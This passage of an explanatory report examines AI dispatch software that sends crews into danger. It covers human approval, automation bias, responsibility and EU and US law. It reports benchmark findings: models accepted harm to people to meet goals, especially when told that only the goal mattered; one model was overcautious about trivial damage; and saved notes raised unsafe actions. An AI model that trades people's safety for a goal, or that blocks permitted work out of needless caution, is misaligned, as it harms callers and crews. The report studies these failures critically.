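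People were harmed in 1,428 of the scenarios. In another 1,012, only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture were harmed, and the sensible choice was to accept the damage. This second set identifies models that avoid even trivial harm. If *H* is the percentage of cases in which a model avoided harming people and *C* is the percentage in which it accepted damage to objects, the overall score is 2*HC* / (*H* + *C*), which is low if either number is low.

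| Model | Avoided harming people (*H*) | Accepted damage to objects (*C*) | Overall score | *H* after being told that only the goal matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 34 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 | 1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87% | 44% | 59 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 | 90% |

The last column shows the effect of adding the instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters". Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harm to people in more than half of the cases without this instruction, and almost never with it. Control room staff wouldn't give that instruction, but they might well tell their software to meet a response-time target.

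Simhi and colleagues also asked the models which option was more harmful, and the models' answers were close to those of human raters. The researchers conclude that the models recognised the harm but gave it too little weight. That is a fair reading of the results, but the scenarios stated the harm outright, whereas a dispatcher has to work out from a whisper or a gas reading whether there is any danger. *ManagerBench* therefore tests only how models weigh a danger they have been told about.

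It is also an imperfect guide to dispatch. The physical harms were only minor injuries and temporary illness, and nobody died if the manager missed the goal. A dispatcher may have no harmless option, because holding the crew back can kill the caller. Claude Sonnet 4 looks safest in the table's second column, but in the cases that tested whether it would give up its goal to protect objects, it did so 87% of the time. A dispatcher that cautious might leave people in burning houses. The models also had to choose one of two options, whereas a good dispatcher often finds a third, such as calling back or sending the crew to wait nearby.

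The *ManagerBench* tests took place in August and September 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found a related weakness in a newer model, GPT-5.6. The model saved notes from sessions in which someone had told it to prioritise speed, and it could read them during later tasks. With these notes, its rate of unsafe actions rose in all four comparisons, from 7% to 29% in one and from 35% to 49% in another. When it had the full transcript of the earlier session instead of its own note, the rate stayed near the original level, perhaps because the transcript kept the context in which speed had made sense. The tests didn't involve physical danger to people, but control-room staff who tell their software to clear the queue during a storm should still check that the instruction doesn't carry over to the next night.

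### What a sufficient test would measure

A sufficient test would measure all three abilities on the agency's own calls and compare the software with the agency's dispatchers. The best starting point is O'Hara's proposal, in which the software would make recommendations without sending anyone, and dispatchers would make their decisions without seeing those recommendations. O'Hara wants the comparison to continue after the agency adopts the software, so that the agency can tell when the software stops working well.

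An agency that runs both sees the result of only one decision. If the dispatcher holds a crew back when the software would have sent it in, nobody learns for certain whether the crew would have been hurt. But somebody usually reaches the address eventually and finds out whether there was a gunman or a gas leak. The agency can therefore compare the judgements of danger with what was there, even when it can't tell whether the order was right.

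Suppose the software and the dispatchers agree on 950 of 1,000 orders. The agency can investigate the other 50 and count how often each was right about the danger. It should also check a sample of the 950, because both may have missed the same hazard.

Testing the software by counting crew deaths alone would take too long. If one order in 10,000 kills a crew member, the chance of seeing no deaths in 30,000 orders is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A fire service that gives 1,000 orders into danger a year would therefore need 30 years without a death to be reasonably confident that its software's rate of fatal orders is below one in 10,000. The test should also count more frequent events, such as injuries, near misses, emergency withdrawals and crews arriving without a warning that the control room could have given them.

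The agency should also test how the software handles faulty data and instructions to act faster. It could replay old incidents with a dead gas detector, a badge reader that records no exits or a GPS position 200 metres out, and check whether the software reports the problem or carries on as before. It could then replay the incidents with an instruction to shorten response times. If many more of the software's orders now send crews into places it previously judged too dangerous, the agency will know that its own targets can override the software's assessment of danger.

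A test that counts only harmful orders would favour software that rarely sends anyone. *IatroBench* (2026) shows how this can happen in medical advice. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus did almost no harm through what they told people but some harm by withholding help, and a test that measured only harmful advice would have ranked them safest. A dispatch test therefore needs to count both harm to crews and callers who die or get worse because a crew waited.

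The agency should report the two counts separately and for each type of incident, since combining chemical leaks with kitchen fires could hide poor judgement about the leaks. If the vendor replaces the model, the agency needs to repeat the tests before letting the new one send anybody, since good results for one model are weak evidence of how well another will judge danger.

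## Does human approval catch bad orders, and what does the delay cost?

An agency that runs these tests learns how often its software's orders are wrong. Requiring a person to approve each order may change how often crews receive wrong ones, because the approver will stop some bad orders and probably some good ones. Supporters of human approval expect the approver to stop mostly bad orders. Supporters of automatic dispatch reply that approvers rarely stop anything and that the delay harms callers. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, although the best trials concern patients waiting for ambulances rather than crews sent into danger.

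### Why checking gets worse as software gets better

Managers automate a job because a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine's work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mostly about industrial process plants, calls this an impossible task. If a computer weighs more facts than the operator can, by more exact rules and in less time, the operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

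Attention is another problem. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" takes even less attention. If a dispatcher reviews 20 proposals a shift and one in 200 is wrong, she will see a wrong one about once every ten shifts.

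The half-hour limit is most serious for human veto, because a supervisor with a veto may have nothing to do but watch. Someone who must approve each order has to act each time. But Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Most control rooms have such competing tasks on a busy night, so people approving orders may become complacent too.

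Skills also fade without use. An operator usually takes over from a machine because something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual even though automation has given her less practice. Bainbridge worried that people supervising automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. The same could happen in dispatch. A dispatcher who has only ever approved proposals has little to compare them with, so she may miss an odd one that someone who had chosen crews herself for ten years might notice.

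Experienced operators also keep predictions in their heads. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Hou and colleagues summarise Mica Endsley's work on situational awareness, in which people notice what is happening, understand what it means, and then anticipate what will happen next. Endsley calls this last step *projection*. Hou and colleagues report her concern that AI weakens it by giving people a series of recommendations instead of an understanding of where events are heading.

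Suppose a storm is moving up a valley. A dispatcher who has been choosing crews all evening expects the river road to flood within twenty minutes, so she won't send her last free crew along it. If she had instead spent the evening approving the software's proposals, forty of them and all sensible, she might not expect the flood. If the software then failed, she would need a quarter of an hour to catch up, and the callers can't wait that long.

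All this makes it likely that approvers will miss errors, but it doesn't show how many. Experiments in emergencies give a better idea.

### Following a faulty robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building after seeing it make mistakes. The robot first led each of the 26 participants to a conference room, and it did this badly for half of them. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) explains that it sometimes went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm.

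Each participant opened the door to find smoke and the robot, now lit in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs.

This result is less damning than it sounds because the smoke was in the hallway the participants had used to enter, so a back exit could have been a reasonable choice, whoever suggested it. Smaller follow-up studies provide stronger evidence. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the safe route they already knew. According to the institute, which counts 42 volunteers across all the studies, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

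The volunteers may also have followed the robot for reasons that wouldn't apply in a real fire. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered that the volunteers may have known they weren't in danger, felt it was polite to follow the robot, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. However, *The Development of Overtrust*, a later paper, notes that people in the researchers' earlier virtual experiments did not follow a faulty robot, and suggests that a feeling of danger may increase trust. That is possible, but the virtual experiments also differed in other ways, such as not having a physical robot.

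The experiment's age matters less than it would in a test of AI, because a hidden researcher controlled the robot. The experiment tested how people respond to a machine that seems able to guide them. Since 2016, people may have become more sceptical of such machines or more used to obeying them.

The volunteers were in the crew's position, because the robot was directing them through the danger, whereas a supervisor approving an order from another town can't smell the smoke. The experiment therefore weakens the case for relying on the crew's power to refuse at least as much as the case for relying on an approver. The volunteers could see the exit signs, and nobody would have punished them for leaving by the front door. But most of them were students, and firefighters are trained in when to refuse an order.

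*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a later review, also raises the concern that people may wait for a robot to appear before they start to leave. Similarly, a crew used to getting every instruction from a screen might stay in a dangerous place because no instruction to leave has appeared.

### Ignoring a correct warning

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. A control room can have both problems at once, and fixing one can worsen the other. For example, dispatchers who are told that they trust the software too much may start ignoring its correct warnings.

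Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, found something close to disuse in Copenhagen. During emergency calls, their software estimated, second by second, how likely it was that someone's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software either showed a conspicuous warning on the dispatcher's main screen or only recorded the warning, and the choice was random. The main comparison covers 654 calls that passed the threshold and that the national register later confirmed as cardiac arrests.

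Dispatchers who saw the software's warning recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests, or 93.1%. Those who didn't see it recognised 304 of 336, or 90.5%. The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise the arrest, although the software had detected it roughly 20 seconds earlier. In 22 calls the dispatcher never recognised the arrest despite a correct warning on the screen.

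The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical. Across all the calls the software processed, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5%. But only 17.8% of its warnings were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every warning would have detected 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 extra journeys for each extra arrest.

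Those journeys would have increased the total by only 2.7%, which seems acceptable for catching 54 cardiac arrests. But during a call, the dispatcher sees only another warning from software that has been wrong more than four times out of five.

Software that warns of danger to crews would probably have the same problem. Few callers have a gunman in the house, so if the software is sensitive enough to catch those cases, most of its warnings will be false. After a month of false warnings, an approver may ignore a correct one and send the crew straight in.

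The trial supports automatic dispatch for cardiac arrests, since the software's better detection was largely wasted because a person had to act on it. It also shows how many unnecessary journeys automatic dispatch would cause. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training in using the warnings, so dispatchers with that training might do better.

### Taking advice about who needs the ambulance

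In a newer trial, advice did change dispatchers' decisions. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied two Swedish control rooms between February 2021 and December 2024. The trial covered moments when an ambulance became free and two or more low-priority patients were waiting. Software estimated each patient's risk from details such as age, the answers to the standard questions and the nurses' notes. In a randomly chosen half of these situations, the dispatcher saw which patient had the highest estimated risk. The dispatcher then spoke to the nurses who had assessed the patients and chose which patient would get the ambulance.

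The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to be sickest, according to a standard score based on vital signs such as pulse and temperature. Ties counted as correct, so even random choices would often have counted as correct.

| How the patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the software's advice | 62.5% |
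| By dispatchers with the advice | 68.3% |
| By always following the software (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers with the software's advice did better than dispatchers without it, but they would have done better still by always following it. They chose the software's patient 80.9% of the time and overrode it in the other 19.1%. On this measure, human review lowered the overall result by 3.9 percentage points, so when dispatchers overrode the software, its choice must have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs (3.9 ÷ 0.191).

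The software also showed how confident it was, which should have helped dispatchers judge when to check more carefully. Its choice was right 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. But dispatchers followed it almost equally often, 81.7% of the time when confidence was high and 80.3% when it was low.

The result is fragile. The trial included 1,245 situations, fewer than the 1,500 its designers wanted, and the gain from 62.5% to 68.3% only just passed the usual test for statistical significance. Spangler and colleagues say that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data can make it fail that test. Their calculation about always following the software is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they did it after the trial.

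More importantly for orders into danger, the trial excluded the situations in which a human reviewer is most useful. Before asking for the comparison, dispatchers had to rule out cases where the choice depended on the patients' locations or on conditions at the scene, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. The trial therefore tested how well people correct software when they have little to add beyond what the nurses learned on the phone. The supervisor at the chlorine plant, by contrast, could add a great deal by finding out about the badge reader.

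The trial also gives some reassurance about the decay that Bainbridge described. Over nearly four years, Spangler and colleagues found no clear change in how often dispatchers followed the advice, and the dispatchers' choices without it didn't get worse. But they used the tool for only a small part of their work, so they had plenty of practice deciding for themselves. Dispatchers who approved software's proposals all day wouldn't get that practice.

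Advice needn't slow people down. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it. A control room that moves from unaided dispatch to software with human approval may therefore get faster, though it would still be slower than with automatic dispatch.

### Seattle's prompts

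Agencies that use such software outside a trial may not know how well their dispatchers check it. The Seattle Fire Department uses software from the Danish company Corti on live calls. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that the software monitors every 911 medical call and prompts the dispatcher when it detects one that might suit a nurse line in Texas, where nurses can suggest a clinic or a telephone consultation. Transferred callers who need an ambulance may wait hours for it, and the city doesn't track those waits.

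The department says that dispatchers have ultimate authority over every call and that nobody penalises them for ignoring a prompt. This is formally human approval, but the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts, which began in December 2023, with increasing the number of calls sent to the nurse line. Corti said in a press release that the increase was 50%, which the department has since corrected to 32%.

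Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of that increase the prompts caused. It is also unclear whether the increase was good. Dispatchers may previously have sent ambulances to people who only needed advice, or they may now be referring people to a telephone line when they need an ambulance. The department told Beekman that it had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off.

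Sayre, who also co-authored the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but they didn't, possibly because some dispatchers follow most prompts while others ignore them. In 2025 he said the next step was to turn the software on for more serious calls.

A bad prompt in Seattle puts the caller at risk rather than a crew. But an agency that sends crews into danger could give the same assurance about its dispatchers' authority while knowing just as little about how they use it.

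### When approval is worth the wait

Human approval reduces expected harm when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *d* × *v*

where:

- *e* is the share of the software's orders that are wrong;
- *c* is the share of those wrong orders that the approver catches;
- *L* is the expected harm to the people sent by a wrong order, in lives;
- *d* is the delay that approval adds, in minutes;
- *v* is the harm that each minute of delay does to the person who needs help, also in lives.

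The left side is the average harm that approval prevents each time the software proposes an order, and the right side is the harm that the wait causes. The table applies the formula, with illustrative numbers, to a cardiac arrest in the street, the search for the missing worker in the chlorine storage room and a routine inspection inside an empty tank.

| | Street cardiac arrest | Storage room rescue | Routine tank inspection |
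|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders (*e*) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Harm from a wrong order (*L*) | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Delay in minutes (*d*) | 0.4 | 1 | 30 |
| Harm per minute of delay (*v*) | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0 |
| **Harm from waiting (*d* × *v*)** | **0.02** | **0.013** | **0** |
| Harm prevented if *c* = 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Harm prevented if *c* = 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| Harm prevented if *c* = 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.018 | 0.0045 |

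For the cardiac arrest, the 0.4-minute delay is the 24 seconds that CONFIRE's dispatchers used to spend on their most urgent medical calls. The Copenhagen trial's registration, as MedPath reproduces it, gives a figure of 10% a minute for the time before resuscitation starts, and *v* is half that because a caller can begin resuscitation while the ambulance is on its way. The storage room figures come from the earlier arithmetic, with the 0.2 lives lost by waiting for the fire crew divided by fifteen minutes.

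In a cardiac arrest, the delay from requiring approval before dispatch would do over 200 times as much harm as the approval prevented, even if the approver caught nine in ten wrong orders. If only 18% of these calls turned out to be cardiac arrests, as with the Copenhagen warnings, the delay would still do about 40 times the harm prevented. A dispatcher can still check for danger while the crew is driving, as SECAmb's dispatchers do.

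In the tank inspection, by contrast, nobody is waiting for rescue, so *v* is zero and approval is worthwhile if the approver ever catches a bad order. A permit to work can therefore reasonably take half an hour.

In the storage room case, waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the approver catches at least two thirds of the wrong orders (0.013 ÷ 0.02). A supervisor who phones the plant and hears about the badge reader might catch that many, but one who glances at the screen and presses the button probably won't.

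A longer delay also lets her catch more wrong orders. Suppose that with thirty seconds she can only read the proposal and catches one wrong order in ten. On average, her check prevents 0.002 deaths and the delay causes 0.007. With a minute she can phone the plant and catches eight in ten, which prevents 0.016 deaths, while the delay causes 0.013. With five minutes she can question everyone on the shift and catches nineteen in twenty, which prevents 0.019 deaths, but the delay causes 0.067. In this example, approval prevents more deaths than it causes only if she has time for one useful phone call and doesn't take much longer.

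The formula overstates the benefit of approval because it leaves out good orders that the approver wrongly stops. The Swedish trial suggests that these mistaken refusals can matter. Suppose that 80% of the orders to enter the storage room are right, that the supervisor stops one in ten of those, and that each mistaken refusal leads to a net loss of 0.15 lives. This adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.012, lives per order to the harm from approval and brings the total to 0.025. Even if she caught every wrong order, she would prevent the loss of only 0.02 lives per order, so her approval would do more harm than good.

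Better software weakens the case for approval because there are fewer errors to catch and people may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an upgrade cuts wrong orders to enter the storage room from 20% to 2%, and the supervisor, who now rarely sees one, catches 30% of them instead of 90%. Expected deaths from the errors she misses, *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, fall from 0.002 to 0.0014 per order, a drop of only 30%, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors.

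The formula also assumes that a rescuer's death and a caller's death are equally bad and that one can make up for the other. Some people think rescuers' deaths should count for more, because the employer sent them into danger. If a rescuer's death counted double, the supervisor at the chlorine plant would need to catch only a third of the wrong orders. Doubling would hardly change the result for the cardiac arrest, where approval would be worthwhile only if each crew death counted for more than 200 patients' deaths.

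Others reject any such exchange rate and want a fixed limit on the risk to crews, like the weather limits American air ambulances follow. They care most about the harm from bad orders that the approver misses. If the limit were 0.003 expected deaths per order, software with a 20% error rate could send people into the storage room only with an approver who caught at least 85% of its errors, even if waiting for approval led to more deaths than it prevented. People who defend approval on grounds of responsibility don't have to accept the formula either, but they should acknowledge the harm the delay causes.

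### What makes approval real

An approver needs enough time to check an order. Hou and colleagues summarise studies in which people followed AI advice less blindly when they had enough time to consider it, and relied on it more when they had little time beforehand to observe the situation. So it helps to tell the approver about the alarm as soon as it sounds, before the software has worked out whom to send. A dispatcher who took the original call has a similar advantage over a manager who joins when the proposal appears.

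Some orders can't wait for a check. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A similar rule would work for dispatch. If an agency can't wait for a person to check an order and can't trust the software without a check, it shouldn't set up work that depends on such orders.

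The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the software. If the badge reader is faulty, a second screen showing the same badge log will repeat the error. Bainbridge reported a suggestion that plants wire their most important instruments directly to the operator's displays and use computer displays for the details. A control room could similarly let the approver hear the caller's own words as well as read the software's summary.

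A more demanding check would make the approver choose a crew before she sees the software's choice. This prevents her from simply agreeing, but it takes time. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. A control room could therefore reserve this check for the most dangerous orders and a small random sample of the rest.

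Approvers also need to keep practising without the software. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. Copenhagen's dispatchers got this practice by accident, because overloaded servers caused the software to miss about a quarter of their calls. Planting fake errors among live proposals is riskier. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system that seems to fail often. Simulated incidents avoid this problem because approvers know they aren't live.

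That practice should include a short checklist. Hou and colleagues cite a study of paramedics in a simulated cardiac emergency, in which high stress impaired communication and memory but not well-rehearsed checklist steps. For the storage room, the list could be just three questions: who last saw the missing worker, whether the instruments are reliable and what the rescuers know. The supervisor is more likely to ask about the badge reader at 2:10 a.m. if he has asked the same question in twenty drills.

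Finally, the agency needs to record when approvers refuse and what the crew or anyone else later finds at the scene. Suppose 2% of its software's orders sending people into danger are wrong and approvers catch half of the wrong ones. The agency should then see about ten justified refusals in every 1,000 orders. The chance of seeing none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so seeing no refusals at all would be strong evidence that the software is better than the agency thinks or that its approvers aren't checking.

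Setting a target for refusals would be a mistake, because approvers could meet it by stopping good orders. The agency has to find out whether each refusal was right, and it should investigate a sample of approvals the same way. Seattle's dispatchers can ignore a prompt without penalty, but they can't learn whether they were right to ignore it unless somebody finds out what happened to the caller.

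## Who answers for a wrong order?

Defenders of human approval want fewer bad orders, and they also want a named person behind each order who can explain it to the family if a firefighter dies. Critics reply that a name in a log may show only who will take the blame. The two sides disagree about whether an approver is responsible for an error she had little chance of catching.

### Responsibility or only blame

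The critics' best-known phrase, "moral crumple zone", comes from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that less force reaches the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

This could happen in a well-run control room. A dispatcher who sees a wrong proposal once every ten shifts and catches nine in ten will still miss one about every 100 shifts. With ten such dispatchers on duty, the control room will miss about one every ten shifts. Most of those orders will hurt nobody. When one does hurt someone, the agency can call it human error and discipline whoever approved it, although the agency could have predicted that somebody would approve a wrong order.

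Amazon similarly criticised its contractor's dispatcher after the Edwardsville tornado. The criticism was fair, but the dispatcher was waiting for word from Amazon and had little power to change that arrangement.

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring oversight can make matters worse. People mostly can't do the checking the rules require, and the rules then legitimise flawed tools, because officials feel safe using software they wouldn't trust without oversight.

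Suppose 5% of a program's orders into danger are wrong, which is too many for any fire service to let it run unsupervised. The vendor says a person will approve every order. If the service assumes she will catch nine in ten of the errors, it expects one bad order in 200. If she catches only one in ten, it gets about one in 22. In that case, her approval has made the software acceptable to buy without making it much safer. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar complaint that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

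Before an institution uses the software, Green would make it show that the software suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review. For dispatch, this would mean measuring how many wrong orders approvers catch before relying on their approval.

Defenders of human approval have a good reply to Elish. Removing the approver doesn't give the family anyone better to ask. The vendor can say the agency chose the software, and the agency can say the vendor built it, but nobody in either organisation thought about this crew and this house. That is close to the responsibility gap that worries philosophers. A tired approver at least considered the order for a few seconds, and she can say what she saw.

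This reply works when the approver could have acted differently. If she has a minute, a telephone and the authority to refuse, she is responsible for what she approves, much like a supervisor who signs a permit to work. If she has only four seconds and a summary on a screen, her testimony about the order can help investigators, but she can't fairly be held responsible for it. Whether approval makes her responsible or only exposes her to blame therefore depends on her working conditions, most of which the agency sets.

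### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban automatic emergency dispatch but lists it as *high-risk*, so the companies that sell such systems and the agencies that use them must meet extra requirements. Point 5(d) of the high-risk list (*Annex III*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency first response services such as police, firefighters and medical aid, or sets priorities among those dispatches.

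The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the requirement closest to human approval. The vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the vendor must enable those people to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or reverse a decision, and stop the system.

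None of this requires a person to approve an order before it goes out. Article 14 requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The EU's lawmakers could have required approval for dispatch too, but they didn't.

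On O'Hara's scale of automation, both human approval and human veto can satisfy Article 14. The fourth level, where nobody has a practical chance to stop the order, is harder to defend, because overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". An agency could argue that recalling a crew by radio reverses the order. That argument is reasonable for an ambulance eight minutes from a cardiac arrest, but poor for two workers a minute's walk from a room full of chlorine, because there is so little time to recall them.

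Green's criticism still applies to the passage on automation bias. It is easy to tell dispatchers that they tend to trust software too much, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. But a regulator could still invoke the word "effectively". If a test showed that approvers caught one bad order in ten, the agency would struggle to call their oversight effective.

An agency that uses a high-risk system is its *deployer*. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, manage the data they feed into it and report risks and incidents. They must also tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. Crews would therefore know that software helps dispatch them, but this duty wouldn't require the agency to tell them what information the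 software has about a particular address.

IAPP warns that many companies offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that should make them intervene, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Control room staff could write all of this down in an afternoon, and any item they couldn't fill in would show them a gap in their oversight.

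The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires a serious incident in which someone dies to be reported immediately once the vendor or deployer has established its link to the system. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the report is due within ten days if the system may have caused a death, compared with 15 days for most serious incidents. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads to a death "directly or indirectly". The duty to report may therefore still apply even if a dispatcher approved the software's mistaken order.

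The Act can lead to fines, but it doesn't decide who compensates the family. That remains a matter for liability law.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus law moved the date for point 5(d) and the rest of Annex III to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

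Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed, so late standards won't delay it again. But systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A fire service that installs dispatch software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.

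### Which dispatch software the Act covers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples for point 5(d). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed in July. According to Legal 500, the final version had not appeared by 20 November 2026. The final version won't be binding, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. National regulators will probably follow the guidelines anyway.

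| What the software does | Status in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns urgency to emergency calls and routes responders | High-risk | It classifies calls and dispatches |
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps to classify the call |
| Recommends how to allocate staff against a wildfire | High-risk | It guides dispatch, although staff still decide |
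| Interprets weather data so that commanders can position crews before a fire | Exempt | The work is preparatory, and people evaluate and confirm it |
| Transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords | Outside | It doesn't evaluate or classify the call |
| Models how a wildfire might spread | Outside | It has no link to dispatch |

The software in the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial closely matches the second row. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a vendor can't take a system off the list by having someone click "approve". This partly answers Green's worry, because under the law, an approver can't substitute for testing the software.

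The line between transcription and classification is much less satisfying. The call-taker in Lowell missed the word "shooting". A tool that raised the call's priority after detecting that word would be high-risk, but a tool that only displayed the transcript would not. Yet if the transcript said "shouting" instead, the officers would be just as unprepared.

Industrial crews may get less protection than firefighters. Suppose a gas company's software sends the nearest qualified technician to a leak. Point 5(d) covers her only if she belongs to an emergency first response service, and the Commission largely leaves it to national law to define those services. Point 4(b) covers software that allocates tasks by individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates workers. The draft excludes software from point 4(b) if it allocates work only by location, availability or required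 qualifications.

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the supply of gas, water and other utilities, so it might apply to a gas company's scheduling tool. But under the Digital Omnibus, software performs a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, not if it is meant only to improve efficiency. The vendor will presumably describe the tool as a way to improve efficiency. Software could therefore order someone towards an explosion risk without being classed as high-risk, even though software that assigns cases to lawyers is high-risk if it scores how quickly they answer email.

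Point 4(b) does help people who refuse. The European Commission says that an AI system evaluates workers' behaviour if it marks them down for declining tasks. One of its examples is a scheduler that lowers a worker's priority after she turns down an offer. These rules, along with the Platform Work Directive, would help the courier who loses her place in the queue for staying out of a flood.

The Act also applies only to AI, and its recitals exclude software that merely carries out rules people wrote, so a fire service's written response plan probably isn't covered.

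### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of point 5(d). Control rooms there depend more on professional standards, state law and employers' general duties.

APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* describes a standard that the association announced in October 2025, on best practices for bringing AI into emergency communications centres. It will cover topics including training, cybersecurity, and ethical and legal questions. APCO International lists no finished version. A professional standard of this kind wouldn't bind control rooms by itself, but after a death a lawyer could use it to show what a careful control room does.

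State law affects whether a case reaches court at all. Public agencies often have some immunity from negligence claims, so a family may have to prove something worse, such as gross negligence. Workers' compensation usually pays a dead employee's family without proof of fault, but it mostly prevents them from suing the employer. The details differ between states. These rules give families more reason to sue the software vendor, and they give courts fewer chances to examine how the agency used the software.

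Employers have a separate duty under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 to protect workers from recognised hazards. Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), advice from a law firm to companies, explains that an employer can't delegate this duty to a vendor or an automated tool. If the software fails to flag a hazard, its silence is no defence. (The federal Act doesn't cover state and local government employees, so a city firefighter depends on whether her state has its own scheme.)

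A correct warning that nobody acts on can look worse in court than no warning. Morgan Lewis gives the example of software that repeatedly rates a work area as high-risk for falls while the company adds no protection. An injured worker's lawyers may argue that the company knowingly tolerated the hazard. Where the law allows punitive damages, the claim could reach tens of millions of dollars. If the company reduced the alerts because there were too many, that may look like wilful blindness unless it recorded its reasons at the time.

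Managers who obey the software also take a legal risk. A model may rate a task as low-risk because nobody has yet been hurt doing it, even though the weather has changed or the crew is new. If managers treat that rating as final and someone is injured, lawyers will ask why nobody overrode it.

Hindsight makes both situations harder for the approver. If most warnings about weapons were false, as most of Copenhagen's cardiac arrest warnings were, it would be reasonable for a dispatcher to doubt them. But after a death, the court would focus on the one warning that was correct. To defend her, the agency would also need records of the hundreds that were false.

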